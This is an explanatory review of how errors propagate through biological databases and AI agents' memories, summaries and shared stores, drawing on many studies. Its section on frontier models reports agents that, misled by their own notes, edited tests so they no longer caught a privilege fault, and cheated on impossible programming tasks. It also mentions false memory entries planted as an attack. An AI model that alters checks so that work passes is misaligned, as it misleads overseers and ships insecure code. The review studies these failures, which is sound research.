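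Readers can catch an error only if they know something that the store does not contain, or at least something that the entry contradicts. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* judges that database errors have had a limited overall effect on computational biology, and suggests that checks such as careful analyses and follow-up experiments may have contained them. It also offers two other possible explanations, that errors cancel out or that the volume of good data swamps them.

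Copying only from entries with direct evidence, as UniRule is meant to do, has a similar effect to checking. The wrong share settles at about 9% if half the copies come from those entries and the rest from the whole store, and at about 5.5% if all the copies come from those entries.

The nearest tested protein is often less similar to the new one than the nearest untested protein is, so copying only from tested proteins introduces more new errors. But even if *e* tripled to 15%, the final wrong share would be about 14%, less than half of the 32% that results from copying from any protein, tested or not.

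### How far one error spreads

An entry together with every entry derived from it, directly or through others, is its lineage. In the model, each new entry is a copy with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that it copies a member of a given lineage equals that lineage's share of the store. The expected size *L* of a lineage that began when the store held *N<sub>0</sub>* entries is therefore

$$L = \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{1-f}$$

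With 10% direct evidence, an error made when the store held 1,000 entries has an expected lineage of 100<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 63 entries, by the time the store holds 100,000. An error made at 10,000 entries has a lineage of about eight, and one made at 50,000 has about two. Correcting an error early prevents many more wrong entries than correcting it late, if the correction comes before the error is copied.

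Lineages vary greatly in size by chance. Half of the errors made at 1,000 entries would have lineages of 44 entries or fewer, while one in ten would have more than 140. The recorded cases are at the small end of this range. Promponas and colleagues traced only four copies of the false aconitase record in the four years after its release, though they were not trying to find every descendant.

A lineage of 63 entries in a store of 100,000 is a smaller share than a single entry in a store of 1,000. The lineage has grown, but entries with direct evidence have kept the store growing a little faster. So when the total wrong share rises in the model, it rises because copying keeps producing new errors, each of which starts its own lineage, and not because any old error makes up a growing share of the store.

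Errors can spread exponentially, as the warning says, without making up a larger share of the store. If a store doubles in size at regular intervals, each lineage grows by a factor of about 1.87 with each doubling, but correct entries multiply at least as fast. A growing number of errors makes more work for a curator who has to find and fix every copy, but the chance that a reader picks a wrong entry at random depends only on the share of errors.

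### When some entries attract more copies

Real software looks for the closest match, as an agent's search tool does, rather than picking its sources at random. Errors therefore stay mostly within families of related entries. Some families have much more direct evidence than others.

Suppose half of the families get direct evidence for 50% of their new entries and the other half get none. Because the families do not mix, the wrong share settles at 6% in the first half and drifts towards 100% in the second, so the store as a whole heads for 53%. In a well-mixed store with the same overall rate of direct evidence, 25% of new entries, the wrong share would settle at about 14%. Uneven evidence of this kind may partly explain why Schnoes and colleagues found such different error rates within one superfamily.

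Agents copy some entries far more often than others. If the popular entries are right as often as the rest, this leaves the average outcome about the same, but it makes any single outcome depend more on luck, since one popular entry can determine the content of thousands of others.

The final wrong share depends heavily on whether wrong entries are more or less likely to be copied than right ones. With 10% direct evidence and *e* at 5%, the share rises from 32% to 81% if a wrong entry is twice as likely to be copied as a right one. If it is half as likely, the share falls to 8%.

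Errors could plausibly be copied more or less often than correct entries. Wrongly fused genes get copied more because they tend to score higher in searches, and the AI Village agents included Heifer's supposed validation in their outreach but left out its refusal.

Goudey and colleagues propose that annotation software give less weight to records whose assigned function is doubtful. They note that annotation programs often calculate a confidence score for a result, but databases rarely store it. Later software then treats a weak guess and a strong match alike, and the uncertainty grows with each copy.

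### Deletion, replacement and model collapse

The model also assumes that entries are never removed. Real databases do remove records, but copies of those records can remain. Goudey and colleagues examined the bacterial records in GenBank that state where their annotations came from. About 9 million of them, or 10%, relied on records that GenBank had since removed or merged with others. Many of those sources may have been correct, because curators also remove duplicates, but removing a wrong source did not correct its copies.

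Deleting entries at random leaves the wrong share unchanged, because right and wrong entries are removed in equal proportion, but it changes how fast the share moves afterward. For example, a store might start 1% wrong, with 10% direct evidence and *e* at 5%. If it keeps everything and grows elevenfold, about 10% of it ends up wrong. If new entries instead replace the whole store ten times, each time copying from the previous version, the number of new entries is the same but about 25% of the store ends up wrong. The share is lower when the store keeps everything because some new entries are still copied from the early ones, which are mostly right.

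Expiry dates on agent memories remove old errors, but if the agent rewrites its expiring notes from other notes, they also remove the entries closest to the original evidence. Expiry therefore works better when the agent writes each replacement from the source, such as the current program code.

A related effect can occur when developers train models on text or images that earlier models produced. Over several generations, the models can deteriorate, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call model collapse. Here, too, it matters whether the old material stays. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the real data, but not when the researchers added the output to the real data.

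The copying model counts only right and wrong, so it leaves out one part of model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs as each generation reinforces the common patterns of the one before. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports that nobody had established by 2025 how far model collapse extends to the classification tasks common in computational biology. A developer has to retrain a collapsed model on better data, but the language model behind an agent does not change when its notes go wrong, so someone who still has the original evidence can rewrite the notes without retraining the model.

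## Errors that pass from an agent's memory into its later work

The copying model assumes that an entry without direct evidence repeats an older one, including any mistakes. Annotation software comes close to doing that. An agent doesn't have to copy, because its language model can ignore a retrieved entry, use what it learned in training instead, or detect that the entry conflicts with the task. Only experiments can show how often agents repeat what is in their memory.

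Error propagation occurs when an agent retrieves a wrong entry and uses or copies its content. The error must get into the memory, remain there through later updates, turn up in a search and influence the result. If the agent then saves a new entry containing the error, the memory holds another copy, which can be retrieved even after someone deletes the original.

### Agents that save all their past work

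*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each agent stores its finished tasks along with what it did, and for each new task it retrieves one to four similar past tasks to use as worked examples. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in most of the experiments.

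Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and 2,400 tasks. The researchers repeated this under four rules for what to save, with these success rates:

| What the agent saved | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
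| Work close enough to the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything made two of the agents worse than saving nothing, and made almost no difference to the third.

Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following, which means that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output. They found the same pattern with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The pattern alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers.

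A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks, but replaced its planned paths with the correct ones. The agent then did better, so its own flawed examples had been hurting its performance. When it saved everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened over some 2,000 tasks. Each wrong record could influence the next, so the experiment tested a growing store and not only a single retrieval.

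Even so, most of the wrong records were probably not copies. The patient-records agent failed 83% of its tasks with only its starting examples and 87% when it saved everything, so it would have made most of those mistakes anyway. The four-point difference understates the harm from copying, because a larger memory also supplies examples closer to the task at hand, some of them correct. The last row of the table shows how much correct examples help.

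Xiong and colleagues also had the agents delete records that they had retrieved about five times or more with poor results. When the researchers used the known right answers to judge the results, deletion helped all three agents, and the network agent rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used a language model instead, the same agent fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model misjudged some good records and removed them.

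The reported gain from selective saving and deletion averaged 10 percentage points over saving everything. The largest gains came from checking the agent's work against the correct answer, which is seldom available in real work.

### One error followed through a conversation

Xiong and colleagues compared whole memories. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead followed a single error. They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns each, in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. At turn 3 they replaced the assistant's answer with one of two prepared versions, which differed only in whether one fact was right. The facts concerned things like the user's preferences, plans and routines.

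A wrong answer can affect later turns in two ways. The assistant may save it to memory, or the user may base the next question on it. To separate the two, the researchers ran each conversation four times:

- The memory and the user both received the correct answer.
- Only the memory received the wrong answer.
- Only the user received the wrong answer.
- Both received the wrong answer.

Let *Y* be 1 if the error is present at a later turn and 0 if it is not. The first letter below gives the version that went to memory and the second the version that went to the user, with *c* for correct and *e* for erroneous. The total effect and the effect of memory alone are then differences between averages:

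$$\text{total} = \overline{Y}_{ee} - \overline{Y}_{cc}, \qquad \text{memory} = \overline{Y}_{ec} - \overline{Y}_{cc}$$

They tested two small open models and kept only the conversations in which the wrong answer had entered the memory, 125 for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B. The results therefore describe errors that have already been saved and don't measure how often errors are saved.

In the assistant's ordinary answers, the error faded quickly. For Qwen, the total effect fell from 0.584 one turn after the error to 0.040 after twelve turns. For OLMo, it fell from 0.642 to 0.067. But an answer can leave out an error because the user has moved on to something else, so at each turn the researchers also asked a separate question directly about the fact. They found that an error could disappear from the conversation and still return when someone asked about it. One turn after the error, the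 effects on these direct questions were 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo, and they lasted longer than in ordinary answers.

Memory accounted for more of these lasting effects than the user's questions did. When the error came through both, the combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the two separate effects, and often smaller, because either one alone could be enough to produce a wrong answer.

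### Rewriting a memory or adding to it

The assistant in these tests kept one memory and updated it after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared. Xiao and colleagues also tried a memory that stores each exchange as a separate entry and retrieves the three most relevant. The wrong entry stayed in that memory, and the effect on memory remained high throughout. Protein databases are more like the second kind, because a record usually keeps its annotation unless someone changes it.

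Xiao and colleagues tracked only the error, so their results do not show whether rewriting made the memory as a whole more accurate, or that agents should rewrite their memories often. An error that fades has not necessarily been corrected, and rewriting may lose correct facts just as fast. *KEEPER* (2026), which describes a way to train models to maintain a memory, also warns that wrong claims can survive repeated rewriting. Its tests measure both the errors and the valid facts that remain.

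Deliberate repair worked much better than waiting. Three turns after the error, Xiao and colleagues restored the conversation, the memory or both, and then kept asking directly about the fact. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. Correcting a memory can therefore leave part of the problem in place if the current conversation still contains the error. These results are for Qwen with the rewritten memory. The researchers also knew where the error was, whereas an agent would first have to discover that something was wrong.

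### Why a fading error can still spread

The copying model, in which errors accumulate, is consistent with an error fading within one conversation. The model describes lineages of errors, and a lineage can grow even as each error in it loses influence. Similarly, an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person, even though every patient recovers.

As a rough estimate from Xiao and colleagues' figures, each error led to about 2.6 extra wrong answers over the twelve turns, if its effect on Qwen's ordinary answers shrank by the same proportion at every turn. Suppose an agent saves some of those wrong answers as new entries in a shared store, and each new entry causes another 2.6 wrong answers in someone else's conversation. The number of wrong entries then grows if the agent saves more than about four in ten of the wrong answers, and shrinks if it saves fewer.

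Real agents might fall on either side of that line. The experiment covered one conversation and one memory, so it could not show what happens when other agents read the same store.

### When another record has the right answer

An agent may avoid repeating a wrong entry if it can find the correct fact elsewhere in its memory. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps an assistant that runs on Qwen3-VL-30B and remembers text and images from several sessions. They chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly, altered the records behind the answers, let the rest of the conversation run and asked the questions again.

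Any change to a memory can alter a language model's later output, even if every fact stays the same. So for each altered record, the researchers also ran a version in which they only rearranged the sentences. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the error.

In 133 cases, the researchers replaced the fact with a plausible wrong one. The assistant then answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after a harmless edit. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false facts were still in the memory, and the assistant cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. Removing a fact raised the error rate by 25 points, compared with 43 points for falsifying it.

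The size of the effect depended mainly on whether other records or images still supported the right answer. A false fact increased wrong answers by 68 points when none did, but by only 10 points when some did. Stores that hold several independent accounts of the same thing should therefore be less vulnerable to a false fact, but having other accounts would not help if they were copies of the error. Jiang and colleagues introduced only one error at a time, so they did not test that case.

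The researchers also had the model look for faults in its own memory. When they didn't tell it that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of the cases with a false fact. They conclude that if all the records agree on an error, the model probably needs a signal from outside the memory to find it.

Checking memory without knowing which answers were right can also do harm. In a separate test, a smaller model checked and repaired its memory this way after every question. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong.

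### Where the errors come from

An agent can answer wrongly even when the entries in its memory are correct. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of the smaller model's 467 failures to their first cause. In 38% of these, the agent had the evidence and still answered wrongly. In 34% the search was at fault, in 18% the agent had written the record badly, and in 10% it had lost something in an update. Only the last two groups, 28% of the traced failures, began with a fault in the stored text, and some of those faults were missing details rather than false statements that the agent could copy into later work.

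The balance depends on how the memory works. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 160 failures by hand, 40 from each of four memory systems running on GPT-4.1 mini. For each failure, they looked for the earliest faulty step whose correction would have allowed the right answer.

A system that stored the raw messages and searched them made no errors when writing to memory, because it didn't rewrite anything. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and later updates them, failed in more varied ways. It often kept the general point but dropped the details, and it sometimes changed a fact's date but not the fact itself. EverMemOS also extracts facts, but it made very few errors in doing so. All the systems sometimes had the right evidence and still gave a wrong answer.

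Finding the faulty step is difficult even with a full log of what the system did. GPT-5.4 identified it in 38% of the 160 cases with one search method and 46% with another. Deng and colleagues still raised Mem0's score on a set of conversations from 59.1% to 66.7% by using such diagnoses to rewrite its instructions over three rounds. When they rewrote the instructions from the final answering step alone, without the diagnosis, the score fell to 44.7%.

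Agents also create false entries by recording suggestions as facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after conversations in which someone made a proposal and nobody acknowledged it. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information in 86% to 100% of cases. OpenJarvis also rarely kept the limits on when a proposal applied (4% to 11% of cases).

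Biologists made the same kind of mistake when they copied the name of a protein domain without the word "domain". In both cases the first false entry came from an accurate source, so checking the source for errors would not have prevented the mistake.

### Agents that ignore their memory

Premise 1 is that most new entries derive from old ones, but agents sometimes pay little attention to the old ones. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text included the correct and most recent value in 55 cases, but the agents acted on it in only 30 of them. An agent that overlooks correct entries will presumably overlook some wrong ones too, which slows the spread of errors. But it then has to get its answer elsewhere, and may make a new mistake.

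Models also differ in how often false memory entries change their answers. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. False information in memory changed 17% to 34% of answers from Phi3-14b, an open model, depending on the subject. It changed less than 1% of GPT-5.4-Mini's answers in each subject.

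That is encouraging, but a capable model's training already covers a good deal about networking. This gives the model a second source for the right answer, as the other records did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. There may be no second source for a user's travel plans or a company's internal rules.

### Frontier models

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so their error rates may not apply to the strongest ones. But better models still have trouble with outdated entries. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when newer information has made a stored fact obsolete. The best model, in a group that included frontier models, scored 55.2%. Models often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it.

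*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on frontier models. It studied five Claude models and GPT-5.6, using agents that wrote notes during ordinary tasks and then received those notes at the start of a different task.

In one experiment, Claude models maintained software with correct, locked code and outdated tests. Updating the tests was the right fix, and the agents often wrote that down as a rule. After ten such sessions, they received tasks in which the locked code was broken and the test was right. In one task, a permission check gave an unknown user administrator rights.

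When Claude Sonnet 5 had its own note, it changed the test in 82% of runs so that the test no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3% of runs without memory, and in 1% with the full transcript of the earlier sessions instead of the note. The transcript contained the same experience, so most of the harm came from how the agent had summarised it.

More capable models were not reliably less prone to this. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the same ten sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, by only four percentage points.

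Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in that comparison, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. But after writing notes about users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without notes, none of the five Claude models did so in more than 4%.

These notes were mostly too broad rather than simply false, like the overpredictions in protein databases. In another experiment, users asked agents to stop seeking confirmation during minor coding chores. Liang and colleagues had 599 of the resulting notes rated, and 93% were rated broader than what the user had said.

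The researchers chose later tasks to which the notes did not properly apply, and loaded the notes automatically, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The experiments still show that frontier models can act on their own faulty entries when a fuller record of the same events would have led them to act correctly. The agents could not save anything during the later tasks, so the experiments measure how an error passes from one entry into one piece of work, but not whether it would then enter a new note.

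## Errors that come back in new summaries and rules

An agent that acts on a faulty note leaves a record of what it did. Many agents later review such records and write lessons for future tasks. If the fault is visible in the record, it can reappear in a lesson, even after someone has deleted the original note.

### How a deleted rule returns

Suppose an agent does chores in a simulated house, and its memory contains the rule "Open every cabinet and drawer before using an appliance." Asked to heat an egg, it opens a dozen cabinets and drawers before using a microwave that was in plain sight, and the run counts as a success. Someone notices that the rule wastes time and deletes it, but the record of the run stays. When the agent next looks through its successful runs for useful patterns, it finds this one, in which a long search came before the heating, and writes a new rule: "Search the kitchen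 thoroughly before heating food."

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A wrong entry shapes an agent's work, and a new entry drawn from that work contains the error again. It was ordinary error propagation when the agent read the old rule and opened the cabinets. The new rule reproduced the error without being copied from the old one. When the old rule was deleted, the memory held no second copy to find, and a later search for the old wording would miss the new rule.

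Reproduction also differs from re-derivation, in which the same mistake arises independently each time. The agent's language model may tend to recommend thorough searches whatever the record contains, in which case it would have written the new rule even without the old one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to repeat the run without the old rule and see whether the new one still appears.

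Error reproduction also blurs the copying model's distinction between copies and fresh observations. The new rule comes from a real run, so it appears to have direct evidence, but the old rule influenced what the agent did in that run and therefore what it observed. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a related problem, self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and produces observations that seem to confirm it. An agent that always opens the cabinets first never learns that it could have skipped them. A store can therefore hold less independent evidence than the number of observations in it suggests.

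### What agents lose when they condense

Agents condense their experience because full records are long and mostly contain details specific to one task. A short rule takes up less of the context window, is easier to apply to a new task, and saves the agent from working out the same lesson again. Coding agents also summarise their sessions when the context window fills up, a step developers call compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of coding sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each.

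Condensing a conversation can remove doubts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. In four invented conversations, someone mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. She later lost those rights, but the conversations did not mention it. Both products stored her promotion as a current fact, without qualification, every time. An agent that read the stored fact wrongly approved 69% of her requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversations did mention that she had lost her rights, both products updated the fact and the agent approved none of her requests.

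Models wrongly approved far fewer requests when a claim was hedged. When Kwon gave five models the plain statement that Alice was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. When the statement included "probably", two Claude models approved none and the other three approved 24% to 40%.

Rewriting also removes conditions from rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory 50 times while learning a single puzzle, recolouring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size". The last mentioned only the "maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to measure.

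Summaries can also lose exceptions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined summaries from 44 real coding sessions in which users had set 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall but dropped 36.8% of those that told the agent what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found much lower retention on real coding runs, where no summariser kept more than 28.6%. That study counted only side constraints, which summaries often lose, while the first also counted requirements for the features to build, which survived best. This difference probably explains only part of the gap, since even the most vulnerable kinds of constraint in the first study survived more than 60% of the time.

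Overprediction in protein databases is a similar fault, but it makes a record too specific. An agent's rule more often becomes too general because it has lost the conditions under which it worked. In both cases, the entry claims more than its evidence supports and has no caveat to warn the reader.

An agent can also draw a bad lesson from an accurate record. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 invented tasks with two tools each. A log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed which was more reliable. The better tool then failed once by chance, and a model wrote a lesson about the failure. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log and chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when also given that lesson, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent; without that statement, a recent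 failure might reasonably suggest a current fault. The effect also varied by model and was below ten percentage points for five of the eleven, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Keeping guidance or discarding it

If stored rules lose so much, an agent might do better to keep only records of its runs and write new guidance for each task. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, using three open models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, the agent worked through 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

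They compared four designs. In the last, which they call Anti-Persistence, the agent retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It either uses them as they are or writes guidance from them, such as a strategy based on successes or warnings based on failures. A selector chooses among these options according to what has worked on similar tasks. Afterwards the agent deletes the guidance and keeps the record of the new run. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark after the final round:

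| What the agent kept | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records of its runs | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records only, with guidance made afresh and discarded | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Some of its advantage may come from the selector, so a second comparison is more informative. Wang and colleagues ran the same design, except that they stored the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. Discarding was better in all four combinations they tried, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

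The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, where success rose from 26.7% with stored guidance to 54.7% without it. A basic agent with no memory reached 29.3% on the same tasks, so storing the guidance had cancelled all the benefit of experience. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was already better at the tasks.

These results are good evidence that stored guidance did harm, but they don't show how much of the harm came from error reproduction. Even if a stored rule never leads to a new rule, it can mislead every later run that retrieves it and crowd more useful text out of the prompt. Discarding guidance doesn't rule out reproduction either, because faulty temporary guidance still shapes the run, and the agent keeps the record of that run.

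### Whether bad rules have bad descendants

Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction more directly by recording which stored rules the agent had in front of it during each run. If the agent later drew a new rule from that run, they counted the earlier rules as its parents. They flagged a rule as harmful if test tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. The chance that one attempt at writing a rule adds a flagged rule with a flagged parent is then

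$$\Pr = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here *q* is the chance that the agent draws on a run in which its context included a flagged rule, *α* is the chance that the new rule is flagged in that case, and *η* is the chance that the agent then stores it. Deleting a bad rule does not bring *q* to zero, because the records of earlier runs remain. Under Anti-Persistence, the agent stores no rules, so *η* is zero.

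In most of the six settings Wang and colleagues examined, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than rules without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores. Wang and colleagues say this association does not establish a cause. A rule about difficult tasks may be flagged because agents retrieve it for difficult tasks. Its descendants come from records of the same tasks, so they may be flagged for the same reason without having inherited any error. The size of the association is also uncertain because the published figures don't include the number of rules in each group.

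Two of Zhang and colleagues' cases each show one half of the cycle. Both used puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI test, in which a solver infers from examples how to transform grids of coloured cells. In the first case, GPT-5.4's memory had shrunk to a single rule about objects inside a frame. Given a puzzle that required only removing one colour, the model treated that colour as a frame and failed all ten tests, although it passed all ten without memory. A comment in its code restated the rule, so the fault was visible in the record of the run.

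In the second case, GPT-5.4 updated its memory from both successful and failed attempts. It treated a recurring fragment of failed code as a deliberate technique and based a rule about "glyph-like objects" on it, although none of the puzzles worked that way. Two of the five rules in its final memory were versions of this rule. So a faulty rule can affect the record of a run, and faulty work can become a rule, but Zhang and colleagues did not trace a single error through both steps. How often the full cycle occurs is still unknown.

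### Rewriting a memory after every task

Rules can also get worse even when every record behind them is correct. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. When it wrote its rules from all the solutions at once, it solved 18. When it updated its rules after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. The gap was smaller across ten runs of the experiment, in which it solved an average of 70% of the puzzles with a single update and 56% with repeated updates.

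Testing a model on puzzles it has already solved can exaggerate a decline, because some of the first successes may have been lucky. A larger test, with 33 puzzles, avoids most of this problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Without memory, it solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts, but after ten rounds of updates it never solved 13 of them.

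The old rules could not have spoiled the records in these tests, because the records were correct solutions supplied by the researchers. The damage must have come from the writing. To find out which part of an update was responsible, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it learned from 400 puzzles, one at a time. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same types:

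| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It had no memory | 38.6% |
| It could rewrite earlier rules | 43.2% |
| It could see earlier rules but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| It could see earlier rules, and add or delete | 64.0% |
| It could not see earlier rules and only added new ones | 70.0% |
| It kept the solutions and wrote no rules | 76.6% |

These figures do not clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting added 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the earlier rules added another 20. The model seems to have carried faults over from the old rules, even though it was also shown a correct solution. That is closer to copying than to error reproduction, since no run took place between the old rule and the new one.

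Hiding the old rules helped when the model updated its memory after every puzzle, but not when it updated after every eight. Hiding them also kept the model from noticing duplicates, and the memory eventually outgrew the context window.

Stronger models showed a similar pattern when they had full control over their memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its memory still helped at the end. Measuring from the peak somewhat overstates these declines, because the peak is partly luck.

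### Notes written from earlier notes

A long task can require many summaries in a row, each based on the one before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this loses, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played the same game in turn, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played the game eight times and remembered everything. The chain learned less than the single agent with all six models. With four of them, including the two strongest, the chain of eight got about as far as the single agent did in four plays.

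Liu then varied what each agent could read. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of five, in the later rounds of the ten games where it lost most:

| How knowledge passed on | Score |
|---|---|
| Notes written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| Notes written from the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself, without notes | 4.29 |
| One agent that played every game | 4.24 |

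A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every game, so changing agents did not itself lower performance. Writing each note from the full record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 70% of the loss. The figure was 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Telling the agents to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Liu attributes the loss to rules that become apparent only when an agent compares several games. Early players don't recognise the clues they see and leave them out of their notes, so no later player can put the clues together.

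When a note contained a wrong statement, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. GPT-6 Astra repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, the next note left the point out. However, the main problem was missing knowledge. Wrong statements covered only 6% of the facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes and 4% in GPT-6 Astra's.

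*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a similar result for a single compression. Claude reduced 2,000 facts about drugs to a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. When asked about 20 of the facts, it answered eight correctly and said the other twelve were missing. *KV-LTM* (2026) adds, from the same work, that three compressions in a row lost 54% of a project's constraints.

Repeated summarising therefore seems to remove facts from a store more often than it adds false statements, whereas protein databases usually have the opposite problem. Omissions can still cause errors, because if a summary keeps a rule but drops its exception, a reader will apply the rule where it does not hold.

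### When rules are worth keeping

Some of the strongest evidence that condensing helps comes from experiments that also show its dangers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 condense 768 records of household chores into ten pieces of advice. With that advice, a mid-sized Qwen model completed 41 of 48 test tasks, compared with 19 without it. After the much weaker GPT-5-nano rewrote the advice 200 times, the Qwen model completed only 22, losing most of the benefit.

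Wang and colleagues also tested rules they knew to be correct or wrong, using 30 tasks that involve operating everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Correct rules thus helped much more than wrong ones hurt, though 30 tasks are too few to measure a three-point difference.

Checking rules before saving them can help. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, an agent that relied on stored rules succeeded in 46.0% of the shopping tasks, up from 38.7%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56% to 44%, so even rules that pass a check can interfere with guidance written for the current task.

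In a few cases, stored rules also beat raw records. In Zhang and colleagues' app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% with one kind of distilled memory and at most 70% with records of past runs. In Wang and colleagues' science tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 56.3% when it kept both records and rules and 54.1% with Anti-Persistence, a difference within the variation between runs.

The argument that rules save computation is harder to judge. Stored rules did not reduce the number of model calls in Wang and colleagues' tests, but that count doesn't reflect the length of each prompt, and full records are much longer than rules. Full records also keep growing, so an agent eventually has to condense them or select which parts to read. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the context window and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. This takes extra storage and gives the writer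 more to read, but the agents that do the work still receive only a short note.

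## Many agents, one store: wikis and retrieval corpora

Errors in an agent's private notes mislead mainly that agent. In a shared store, other agents read the notes too, and they usually see only the finished entry, so they cannot tell whether the writer checked a fact, guessed it or found it in another entry. They may also find the same statement in several places and take the repetition as confirmation.

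Sharing a store also makes it easier for errors to multiply. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, each error led to roughly 2.6 extra wrong answers in one conversation. If ten conversations drew on the same wrong entry, with the same effect on each, they would produce about 26. The error would then spread if agents saved just one in 25 of those answers to the store, compared with the four in ten needed when only one conversation uses the entry.

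### False agreement

False agreement occurs when several entries share one origin but look like independent support. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 90% of the time. A source is then nine times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false, so each independent source multiplies the odds by nine. With *n* independent sources in favour, the odds are

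$$\text{odds} = 9^n$$

Five independent sources give odds of 59,049 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, they add no evidence, and the odds are 9 to 1.

A reader seldom knows which case applies. Suppose it thinks the five sources are probably independent but allows a 1% chance that they share an origin. The odds become

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.9^5 + 0.01 \times 0.9}{0.99 \times 0.1^5 + 0.01 \times 0.1} \approx 588$$

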